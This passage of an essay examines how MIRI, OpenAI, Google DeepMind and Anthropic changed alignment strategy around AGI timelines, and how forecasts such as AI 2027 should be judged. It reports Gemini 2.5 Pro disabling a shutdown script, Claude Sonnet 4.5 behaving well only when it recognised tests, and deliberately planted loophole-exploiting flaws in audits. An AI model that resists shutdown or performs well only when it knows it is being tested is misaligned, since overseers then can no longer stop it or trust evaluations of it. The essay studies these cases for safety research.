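A reader of the update objected more directly that ten years might be enough. The reader estimated that only ten to twenty people had tried to develop original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists in the late nineteenth century made little progress on light and motion while they assumed that absolute rest existed, and then Einstein's work changed the field very quickly. Slow progress is therefore not proof that a problem is intractable. But because people remember the breakthroughs that happened, this history is a poor guide to how often one comes within a given decade.

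Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't necessarily revive the old research even if they had more time. They think people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to enhance it.

MIRI has survived a change of name and several changes of purpose. The question of how to align superhuman AI remains, but MIRI now mostly argues that nobody can answer it in time. Its agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, while its engineering programme stopped being central to its work. That programme's results are harder for others to use because MIRI announced in 2018 that it would keep most new results private by default.

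The mix of people also changed. At the end of 2024, MIRI was hiring for new teams in communications and technical governance, while still supporting some alignment research. Technical governance studies how governments could enforce limits on AI. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public. It covers the danger that MIRI has studied since about 2003, but was written to persuade people to stop developing superhuman AI.

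### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI set a much more explicit deadline in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team that would aim to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI believed superintelligence could arrive before the end of the decade. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team.

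Leike explained the choice of four years in the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). He wanted a goal that was ambitious but felt achievable, and a result that people could still use if AI progressed very fast. The mid-2027 target was therefore a hedge against the earliest dates in a forecast, and it was also meant to make people work urgently.

OpenAI planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, check that it was trustworthy, and have it work out how to align more powerful systems. To build and check this system, OpenAI proposed to train it using other AIs' evaluations of its work, search its behaviour and internal activity for problems, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether the checks caught them.

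Leike wanted to know by mid-2025 which techniques would make the automated researcher trustworthy, leaving mostly engineering to do. The researcher would be mostly finished by mid-2026, with a year left to use it on superintelligence. If AI improved too slowly to produce a useful researcher, he expected the project to take longer, but the danger would also be further away. If superintelligence looked likely to come sooner, the team would have to adapt. If the models were good enough but the safety work was not, OpenAI would have to tell the public that it had missed the goal.

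OpenAI planned to train AI to do alignment research before it set the deadline. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) lists this as one of three parts of the company's existing approach, along with learning from human feedback and using AI to help people evaluate other AI. Most of the earlier alignment team joined the new one. The deadline added a schedule, a larger staff and a promise of resources.

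#### The promise of computing power

OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. "Compute" means the capacity of specialised chips to train and run models. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the alignment team never learned how to calculate the amount. One of his sources said the pledge could have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

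These readings differ a great deal. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023. At 20% a year, the work would get 20 units for four years, or 80 unit-years. At 5% a year, it would get 20 unit-years. The third reading also gives a total of 20, but a team that lasted less than a year would have received only one or two units.

The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by the date of the announcement. If the company's capacity had grown fivefold by 2027, the promised 20% would have been 4% of the total. OpenAI promised the computing power for "solving the problem", not for the team alone, and expected many of its teams to contribute.

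Kahn's half-dozen sources agreed that the team never received close to 20%. The company allotted it far less in quarterly budgets, and managers regularly refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. OpenAI didn't respond to his request for comment. The sources were anonymous and some had reason to be angry, but Leike also said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. The promise was ambiguous, which made the shortfall harder to challenge, since a manager could always say most of the share would come later.

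#### The end of the team

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, ten months into the four years, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to chips worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. They thought the team had lost the only person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

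Nobody in these accounts says OpenAI closed the team because superintelligence seemed further away. Leike thought the opposite, and Fortune (2024) quotes him saying the company was "long overdue" in getting serious about the implications of AGI. He also complained that safety had taken second place to products. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they wanted close feedback and rigorous testing. Kahn describes this as a shift from preparing for future systems towards testing models under development.

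OpenAI told the remaining members of the Superalignment team that it would reassign them within the company. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization* reported that John Schulman, a co-founder, would lead OpenAI's alignment work, but he too had left by August. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned from OpenAI in protest, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that of some 30 people who had worked on AGI safety, about 16 remained. His count covers more than the Superalignment team. He described those who had left as "individually giving up", but said some former members of the team were doing similar work elsewhere in the company.

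Other members continued the agenda elsewhere. Later in May 2024, Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic to continue it, including the work on automated alignment research. Sutskever co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence the following month. Goldman lists Jan Hendrik Kirchner among the departures, and he appears to be a co-author of the 2026 study in which AI agents corrected known faults in small models. If so, at least one former member was still pursuing the central idea, and had results, two years after the team closed.

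The team also left published research. In December 2023 it described experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as people might one day have to supervise an AI more capable than themselves. Kahn's source said a lack of chips had prevented more ambitious work. The team itself is the only part of this agenda that clearly did not last, and it failed more than three years before its target date.

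#### The target of March 2028

OpenAI has since set another deadline, aiming for an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company met, by its own measurements, a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) traces both dates to October 2025, when The Information described them as a "very specific prediction" by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI now calls the first one a goal. Predictions and goals are easy to confuse here because the company has a large influence on whether such a prediction comes true.

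The new date is about twenty months later than Leike's target for having the automated alignment researcher mostly finished, and the purpose is also different. Leike separated ordinary machine-learning work, such as running experiments, from judgements particular to alignment, such as deciding what to try next when experts disagree about the problem. He expected the field to automate the ordinary work anyway, so he wanted his team to concentrate on the alignment judgements.

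OpenAI's current target covers progress in both AI and alignment. The company says an automated AI researcher "can also be" an alignment researcher, and it gives no date for solving superintelligence alignment. Judging by its figures, agents seem to have advanced furthest on Leike's first kind of work. High-level planning makes up very little of its coding agents' output, and people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

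OpenAI still treats how to align superintelligence as an open question, but it no longer has the deadline it set in 2023. The company says it doesn't know how to get safely all the way to AI that improves itself without people, and that it can't assume safety research will keep pace. In 2023, OpenAI wanted an automated researcher so that it could solve alignment before superintelligence arrived. By 2026, building one had become a company-wide goal, and alignment was one of the things it might help with.

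### Google DeepMind's interpretability team

At Google DeepMind, the mechanistic interpretability team changed its research, while the organisation and much of the staff stayed in place. The team had aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the team gave up that aim in 2025. Its researchers now choose a problem that matters for the safe arrival of AGI and look for a "proxy task", a test on a current model that would show whether they are making progress. They try the simplest methods first, even if these don't involve studying the model's internals. A project that begins from curiosity gets a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, to show promise.

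The team's main example of what went wrong is the sparse autoencoder, which they spent much of 2024 working on. They measured progress by how accurately they could reconstruct a model's internal activity from a small number of meaningful components, and they found designs that did better. But some error always remained, and they didn't know how much was acceptable or whether a smaller error meant the technique was more useful.

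The researchers had predicted that a classifier built from these components would cope better with unfamiliar data, but practical tests showed this was largely false. The technique also did poorly at making models forget particular knowledge, but it was good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. The team decided this wasn't enough to justify the effort the field was putting in, and moved most of its own effort elsewhere.

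Simple methods did surprisingly well. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, and researchers began by reading the model's written reasoning. It seemed unable to reconcile finishing its assigned maths problems with allowing the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied, so they did not go on to examine its internals.

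#### How much the date mattered

The team gives three reasons for changing when it did. Models now show behaviour worth studying, such as recognising when someone is testing them. The team had been disappointed by ambitious work, both its own and other people's. And most existing techniques don't work well on today's large models, long chains of reasoning and agents that act over many steps. The team doesn't cite an expected date for AGI as a reason.

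The team wants its research to pay off within about ten years. It gives extra weight to work that pays off within two to five, because it thinks AGI could come that soon and that those scenarios are the most important to influence. But it also says quick feedback would matter even if AGI were twenty years away, since people make faster progress when they can tell whether their work is succeeding. On this account, the team left its old methods because the results were disappointing, and it had something else to study because models had improved, while the near date mainly adds urgency.

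The near date probably matters a little more than the team allows. The researchers say they can't rule out that complete reverse-engineering would succeed "with time and investment". A team that expected to have forty years could reasonably give that possibility much more weight, even after a year of disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. Those results would still have counted against the technique under any forecast.

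#### The case for the ambitious aim

Amodei's 2025 essay on interpretability contains a good argument for the ambitious aim, although he wrote it before the DeepMind team explained its change. An AI that deceives people might behave perfectly under every test, so observing its behaviour is an unreliable way to detect deception. Amodei wants something more like a brain scan, with a high chance of finding many kinds of problem, including tendencies to lie or seek power. An example from the DeepMind team supports him. A lie detector that catches only explicit plans to lie would do very well on a poorly chosen test but fail against strategic deception. A collection of solutions to known problems could also miss a problem that nobody had thought of.

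Jack Lindsey, who leads interpretability work at Anthropic that the DeepMind team admires, disagrees on a smaller point of method. He finds objective tests useful for confirming an insight but not very helpful while looking for one. In one project he supervised, researchers spent a month or two exploring what makes up a model's "assistant" character before they had a clear goal. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that seemed to represent it, and only then could they ask whether strengthening it made the model harder to manipulate. A strict two-week limit might have ended the project too early.

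The DeepMind team replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is more to discover by chance. It also says its advice is about the next researcher to join the field, and calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several". This position is sensible as long as someone else keeps pursuing reverse-engineering. If most teams followed the same advice, work on the original question would depend on a few people who found it interesting.

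Work on sparse autoencoders continues outside the team for now, and the skills have transferred well to other problems. The method is still useful for exploration. The most valuable result may be the negative one, because the team published it and other groups can avoid repeating the year's work.

### Anthropic's goal for 2027

Anthropic has made the opposite bet about interpretability, with an even earlier date in mind. When Amodei announced the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027, he thought the existing methods were close to succeeding and didn't propose to abandon them. He said Anthropic was "doubling down" and investing in interpretability start-ups, and he encouraged other companies, academics and neuroscientists to join in.

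His optimism came from recent results. Researchers had begun to trace "circuits", groups of components that carry out steps in a model's thinking. For example, when a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates its representation of Texas before answering Austin. But researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and he expected there to be millions. He also thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, in which case the 30 million that Anthropic had found would be about 3% of them.

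Amodei acknowledged that a map of a model's concepts doesn't by itself make the model safer. Anthropic had therefore begun testing whether the methods could diagnose faults. In one exercise, a team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The DeepMind team recommends this kind of proxy task, so the two approaches have moved closer together, at least on testing.

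A later audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives better evidence, because nobody had planted the problem. The Google DeepMind team recounts that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had become good at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Lindsey's team used interpretability to identify a pattern of internal activity associated with this recognition, then subtracted it while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8% of the time, a problem the ordinary tests had missed.

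The best method in that audit found the pattern with a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them. The success therefore supports the goal of detecting problems more than the particular route that Amodei found so promising in April 2025. It also means that DeepMind's pessimism about complete reverse-engineering doesn't show that Anthropic will miss its target, since researchers can detect some problems without fully understanding a model.

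Reliability is harder to achieve. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a post by a researcher who once held the view it criticises, disputes that interpretability is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards for powerful systems. One successful audit can't settle that disagreement, and in the Sonnet case the researchers already suspected that the model could recognise tests and knew which behaviour to look for.

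As of October 2026, Anthropic has less than three months left to meet its target if "by 2027" means before the year starts, and nearly fifteen if it means before the year ends. It will be hard to tell whether the company has succeeded, because "most model problems" implies a total that nobody knows. Anthropic could plant fifty different faults in a set of models and count how many independent auditors find with and without interpretability tools. Finding forty would be impressive, but planted faults may be easier to find than those that training produces by accident.

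The question, the organisation and the research programme have all lasted so far, as one would expect while the goal is still pending. Interpretability researchers can now help audit a real model, and that gain will last whatever happens to the target. They are still far from reliably finding most of a model's problems.

### Whether the date caused the change

These groups expected powerful AI at broadly similar times. The median estimate at MIRI was about 2032, OpenAI thought superintelligence could come before 2030, the DeepMind team took seriously the chance of powerful AI within two to five years, and Amodei thought 2026 or 2027 was possible. Yet MIRI mostly left technical research, OpenAI tried to automate it, DeepMind's researchers abandoned complete interpretability, and Anthropic put more into the field. The date alone can't have determined what they did. They also disagreed about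 which methods worked and what their own organisation could achieve.

A date could still have been necessary to the decision, in that the organisation might not have changed if the date had been later. Someone answering for MIRI under its 2024 update came close to saying whether this was true of the institute. They were comfortable relying on the premise that researchers wouldn't solve alignment in time, and would otherwise be "much less gung-ho" about government intervention.

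But "in time" depends on both the years until AGI and the years the research needs. If MIRI's leaders thought alignment would take fifteen years, changing their AGI forecast from thirty years to nine would change their conclusion, but if they thought it would take a hundred, they would reach the same conclusion on either forecast. MIRI has published a median for the years until AGI. About the time the research needs, it has said only that present understanding is vastly below what is probably needed. Without an estimate of that time, outsiders can't tell how much of MIRI's change to attribute to the date.

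The order of events helps somewhat to show what caused these changes. MIRI gave up on its engineering programme in 2020, before the models that made some of its staff more pessimistic in 2023. The failure of the research therefore better explains why MIRI dropped its old strategy, while the shorter expected wait and the more receptive public help explain why it chose the new one. OpenAI planned to automate alignment research before it set the four-year target, so the target can't have produced the idea, but it probably contributed to the size of the new team and the public promise.

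A lab's budget is better evidence of its priorities than its explanations are. If OpenAI's leaders had acted on the belief that superintelligence might arrive within the decade, the team preparing for it should have had priority when chips were scarce. Kahn's sources say other work took priority. The leaders may not really have held the belief, or they may have held it but thought products, or safety work on current models, mattered more. Records of what they said when they refused the team's requests would help show which is true, but OpenAI has not published them.

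Comparing people within one organisation would also help. MIRI's poll included a researcher who expected AGI in 52 years. The forecasts would look like a cause of the change if researchers who expected AGI late had wanted to continue the technical work and those who expected it soon had wanted to leave it, but more like a justification if opinion had divided according to people's skills or their faith in agent foundations. MIRI published the spread of dates and one signed dissent, but did not match each researcher's date to their preference. Any organisation could easily do this by asking its staff, before a decision, for their timelines, their preferred projects, and the AGI date that would change their choice.

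On present evidence, the near date most clearly affected the ambition and pace of the work at OpenAI and Anthropic. It was probably one of several causes of MIRI's turn to policy, and a minor cause of the changes at DeepMind. The DeepMind team has made a testable claim that it would still want quick feedback even if AGI were twenty years away. If its researchers come to expect a wait that long and return to complete reverse-engineering, the date mattered more than they thought.

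## When a forecast date has been missed and when it has only been revised

None of the forecast dates behind these four groups' decisions has passed yet. When one passes without AGI, critics will probably say that the forecast failed, and the forecaster will reply that the date was only a median. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster, whose 50% claims come true half the time, will see half of their median dates pass without the event.

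### How much a passed date counts against a forecaster

Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 70% by the end of 2030 and 85% by the end of 2035. If 2027 ends without AGI, she drops the half of her probability that fell in 2026 and 2027 and doubles the rest so that it adds up to 100%. Her chance of AGI is now 40% by the end of 2030 and 70% by the end of 2035. Her new median is the date at which her old forecast reached 75%, around the middle of 2032.

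The forecaster hasn't changed her mind, because her original forecast already committed her to a median of 2032 if 2027 passed without the predicted event. A newspaper could still truthfully report that she had moved her date back by four and a half years.

Whether the original forecast was good is a separate question, and the answer depends on what other people predicted. If the forecaster gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a rival gave it only 10%, then they gave 50% and 90% to its not arriving by then. The miss therefore shifts the odds in the rival's favour by 90 to 50, or 1.8 to 1. Someone who had trusted them equally should now put about 64% on the rival. Even a rival who had been certain that AGI wouldn't arrive by then would gain only 2 to 1.

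If she had given a 90% chance by that date, the miss would shift the odds by 9 to 1 in favor of the rival, and someone who had trusted them equally should now be 90% confident in the rival. The same miss is only weak evidence against the less confident forecast she actually made, so we can't judge how badly a forecaster has done without knowing the probability she gave for the date.

Several misses are stronger evidence than one. If a forecaster had given 50% to each of five unrelated events, a rival had given each 10%, and none of them happened, the odds would shift by a factor of about 19 in the rival's favor. AGI can arrive only once, so critics who want this kind of evidence have to look at a forecaster's predictions about earlier developments.

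### Dates that keep receding

Someone who thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year will always have a median wait of about 6.6 years, because that is how long it takes for the chance of no AGI to fall to one half (0.9^6.6 ≈ 0.5). At the start of 2026 their median date is in 2032, and ten years later, if AGI has not arrived, it is in 2042. The date moves a year later every year even though the forecaster has been consistent throughout.

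A consistent forecaster can still be wrong. At 10% a year, there is only a 12% chance of going twenty years without AGI. At 2% a year the chance is 67%, so twenty years without AGI would favour the lower rate by about 5.5 to 1, and a forecaster who repeated "10%" throughout would be ignoring that evidence. Someone who began evenly divided between the two rates should put about 30% on the higher one after ten years without AGI, and their estimate for the following year should fall from 6% to 4.4%. Their median should therefore move later by more than a year for each year that passes without AGI.

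A forecast date that moves later deserves more suspicion if the forecaster never gave it a probability. Almost no outcome could disprove Amodei's statement that a "country of geniuses" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, since "could" is compatible with a chance of 5% or 60%. Suspicion is also warranted if the forecaster changes the definition of what is being forecast. Someone who predicts AI that can do most office work, and a year later predicts AI that outperforms every expert, can move the date without learning anything, or avoid admitting a miss.

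Revisions that always go the same way are suspicious too, although the passing of time complicates this test. The forecaster in the example gave AGI an 85% chance by 2035. That figure falls to 70% if 2027 ends without AGI and rises to 100% if AGI has arrived. She thought these two outcomes equally likely, so her expected figure after 2027 was still 85%, and she couldn't predict which way it would move. Forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it now. A critic should first work out how far the passing of time alone would have moved the forecast, and then check whether the remaining changes keep going one way.

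### Sixty years of predictions

A popular joke is that AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested it on a collection of 257 predictions about AI made from the 1950s onwards. Of these, 95 gave a date for roughly human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction gave a range. About 36% of the dates were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The data fit poorly with a rival theory, that people expect AI just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions with enough information to test this, only 12 fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life.

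Fifteen of the dates had already passed, mostly ones set before the "AI winter" of the 1980s and 1990s, when interest in the field collapsed. Their waiting times were much like those in the other predictions, and Armstrong and Sotala suspected that newer forecasts had the same errors. But fifteen is a small number, and most of the forecasters in the collection had not said how likely they thought AI was by their date, so nobody can tell whether they were overconfident or had given it only an even chance.

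The study's most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016) explained the mistake in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, and both men agreed. They had apparently taken a spreadsheet column to show whether the predictor was an expert, when it recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority. Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups.

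Armstrong then broke down the predictions by profession. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers, 47% among futurists and 13% among everyone else. Armstrong thought that all but the last group still favoured that range, but he called the data "incredibly sparse".

The collection is also biased towards early dates. Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Mitch Kapor bet against him. AI Impacts (2015), the research group that Grace wrote for, pointed out that the original collectors counted only Kurzweil's side as a prediction. The group removed duplicates and other doubtful entries and added some missing ones, which left 65 predictions. It found in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* that people who volunteered a public prediction gave dates about a decade earlier than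 similar people who answered surveys.

This bias matters most for the oldest predictions, which give the field its reputation. The six from before 1980 all gave unusually early dates, but Donald Michie's 1970s survey covered about ten times as many people, and most of the computer scientists surveyed did not expect human-level AI by 2014. The early optimism may have been mainly among researchers who made their predictions publicly.

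Survey forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. According to *2022 AI expert survey results*, the overall forecast for human-level AI was 29 years when researchers had to name the year by which it would reach a given probability, and 46 years when they had to give the probability for a given year. That 17-year difference is larger than most of the revisions that make the news. The history of forecasts is therefore a better reason to distrust precise dates than to assume that AGI will come later than people say.

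### *AI 2027* and its revisions

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, the most closely watched recent forecast. It describes how AI systems could take over AI research and become superintelligent within a few years. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario.

Besides superintelligence, the group forecasts three milestones, and news reports often run them all together:

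- An *automated coder* is AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* is AI good enough that the company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI.
- *Top-expert-dominating AI*, which the group also calls AGI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

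When the scenario came out, the authors considered 2027 the single most likely year (the mode), but their medians were later. For example, someone might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will more likely than not come after 2029. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast case and admitted that changing the year would have been annoying.

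Eli Lifland, another of the authors, set out his and Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* in early 2026. The table combines these forecasts with the group's April update, which moved both medians about a year and a half earlier.

| When they forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
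| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The later dates in 2025 came mostly from new evidence and corrections to the group's models. Between February 2025, when Kokotajlo first gave 2028, and January 2026, his median moved later by about two and a half years. If the yearly chance of AGI were constant, the passage of those eleven months would have moved it by only eleven months. Lifland moved his date partly because the group had corrected its model and partly because of evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down.

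Some newspapers reported these changes as if the authors had confidently predicted AGI for 2027 and then retreated. Lifland objected that several had compared the old modal year with a new median, which makes the change look larger than it was. Some had also attributed to Kokotajlo a date on the group's website that came from Lifland's more cautious assumptions. Lifland acknowledged that the group hadn't displayed its old medians very prominently. The forecast had been revised but could not yet have been missed, because 2027 had not begun.

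In April 2026 the forecasts moved the other way. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was the work of METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do them. Kokotajlo now thought that this length was doubling every four months, rather than the five and a half he had assumed. He also reduced the length of task he thought an automated coder would need to complete with 80% reliability, from three working years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

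His second change altered the standard of evidence but not the definition of an automated coder. Such a change can be reasonable, but it depends much more on judgement than a new measurement does, so it helps that the group reported it separately.

The record passes the test for one-way revisions over the past two years, but does less well before that. Every change in Lifland's median from 2021 to April 2025 made it earlier, by 29 years in all. He said in 2022 that he had badly underestimated progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and that he had earlier adjusted his forecast for a bias towards short timelines among people in the field. The adjustment was sensible, but a long run of revisions in one direction suggests he could have moved further sooner.

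#### Checking the story before the date arrives

The scenario makes many smaller predictions, so people can assess it before 2027 ends. In April 2026 the group estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The blog Second Thoughts objected that this figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. The group itself estimated that AI was speeding up AI research only 17% as much as the scenario had predicted for that point. A reply noted that leading AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

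By August the estimate had risen to 70–90%. AI Futures Project also admitted some clear misses. China hadn't consolidated its AI companies into a national project as the scenario described, and public attention to AI hadn't grown as predicted on the group's chosen survey. A single percentage doesn't show which predictions missed or how much each one matters. For someone choosing safety research, the speed-up of AI research is more informative than revenue, because the scenario's rapid route to superintelligence depends on that speed-up.

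### The surprise of November 2026

That speed-up led to the largest revision so far. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic from the inside and published its findings on November 5, 2026. On a combined score from many tests, Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that METR put the new pace at 1.9 times the old, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

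METR guessed that AI might account for about 80% of the extra speed. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put the speed-up about five months ahead of the original scenario. All of them now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's previous median had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. They put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35–65%, using "AGI" to mean top-expert-dominating AI.

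Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given a speed-up this large by November less than a 4% chance. This is much stronger evidence against the model than a passed median would be. It would shift the odds by a factor of at least 5 toward a rival who had given the same outcome a 20% chance. The group's clearest error so far may therefore be that it expected progress to be too slow, although the press had accused it of the opposite.

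That verdict depends on METR's estimate, and outsiders can check only part of it. Published scores support the claim that progress roughly doubled. The 80% share is a guess, and Anthropic removed much of the evidence for it from the public report, saying it could help competitors speed up their own research. Lifland and colleagues also got different dates from different methods. Their full model, restricted to cases that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman researcher, but they got mid-2028 when they extended the trend in Anthropic employees' own reports of how much AI helped them.

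In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but gave a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a somewhat under 50% chance. He complained that many forecasters were only now making updates they should have made months earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he noted that the public models alone could be read as showing steady progress apart from one jump with the release of Claude Mythos, but the unreleased models made this reading much harder to defend.

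Naam, however, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests favour tidy tasks a computer can mark. Data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work show it handling much shorter tasks than the METR trend or *AI 2027* suggests. At 80% reliability, the length of task AI could handle at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than those forecasts implied. Naam has little comparable data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, so part of the gap may come from differences between the companies as well as between the measures. His evidence is a good reason to doubt that higher test scores will lead directly to automated research, but it doesn't explain away the faster rise in the scores.

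Other forecasters remain much further apart than these revisions might suggest. In late July 2026, the Metaculus median varied with the definition, from August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI to October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported a median of 2050 from its panel of experts, surveyed in April and May. Its superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, gave 2047. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is roughly as demanding as the AI Futures Project's definition, so the gap of about two decades is mostly a real disagreement.

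The panel's date is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Without that condition, the chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40% than 50%. Both sets of answers predate METR's report.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has also moved his date. He wrote in the autumn that AI capable of fully improving itself was more likely to become possible in 2027, not 2028 as he had previously thought. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) traces the change partly to a test of how well AI designs experiments and interprets their results. The test doesn't cover choosing which problem to study, which would matter a great deal for research without people. The quoted statement gives no probability, so it will be hard to say at the end of 2027 whether he was wrong.

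### When people act on the warning

If 2027 or 2032 passes without a disaster, the forecast may have been wrong, the outcome may have been within its stated range, or people may have acted in time. The year-2000 computer bug is a good test of how easy it is to tell these explanations apart, because the date was certain and the outcome is known.

Programmers had long stored years as two digits to save memory, so many programs would read 2000 as 1900. Experts warned that banks, power grids and hospitals could fail at midnight. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars checking and repairing software. Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000.

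People who had worked on the repairs said they had prevented a disaster. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the work had been unnecessary and that organisations could have fixed most systems when they failed. Critics pointed out that Italy, South Korea and many schools and small businesses had done far less and suffered few serious problems, which suggested that the repairs were not all that had prevented a collapse.

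This is good evidence against the worst predictions, but the comparison is imperfect because countries that started late used software that suppliers elsewhere had already repaired, could copy other people's methods, and in some cases depended less on old computers. The bug was also real. A hospital computer in Sheffield that nobody had properly repaired miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Engineers also found many date errors when they tested systems in advance, so the repairs prevented some failures. They probably didn't prevent a collapse of modern life, and some of the money was surely wasted.

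The dispute was hard to settle even with thousands of organisations to compare. There will be fewer comparisons for AGI, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced systems and a pause might cover all of them. AGI might also arrive on the expected date and do no great harm because the safeguards worked. The forecast of the capability would then be right, but the warning about the danger would still look foolish to many people.

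In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it hadn't been clear about whether its forecast dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its supporting documents implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had assumed they didn't. The group decided that its dates would from then on describe progress as fast as is technically feasible. The November forecast for 2027 likewise assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

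A forecast that assumes no slowdown is more useful to someone deciding whether a slowdown is necessary, but a slowdown would leave it untested. Kokotajlo and his colleagues are trying to bring one about, and have published a plan to hold back superintelligence until 2040. Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a Turkish newspaper report from the autumn of 2026, gives Kokotajlo's own estimate of its arrival as about 50% by 2029. If governments adopted the plan and 2029 passed without superintelligence, it would be unfair to count that as a miss.

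The same condition could also become an excuse, since companies delay products for many reasons and almost any delay can look deliberate afterwards. The group could guard against this by stating now what would count as a substantial slowdown, such as a six-month halt to training at two of the three leading companies. It could also publish a second set of dates that accounts for how likely it thinks a slowdown is. Researchers planning their next ten years need the second set more, because they will have to work whether or not people heed the warning.

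## What groups do when an expected date passes

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is still the best-known account of what people do when an expected date passes, but much of it now looks false. People often cite it to explain why a disappointed group clings to its beliefs and tries to recruit others.

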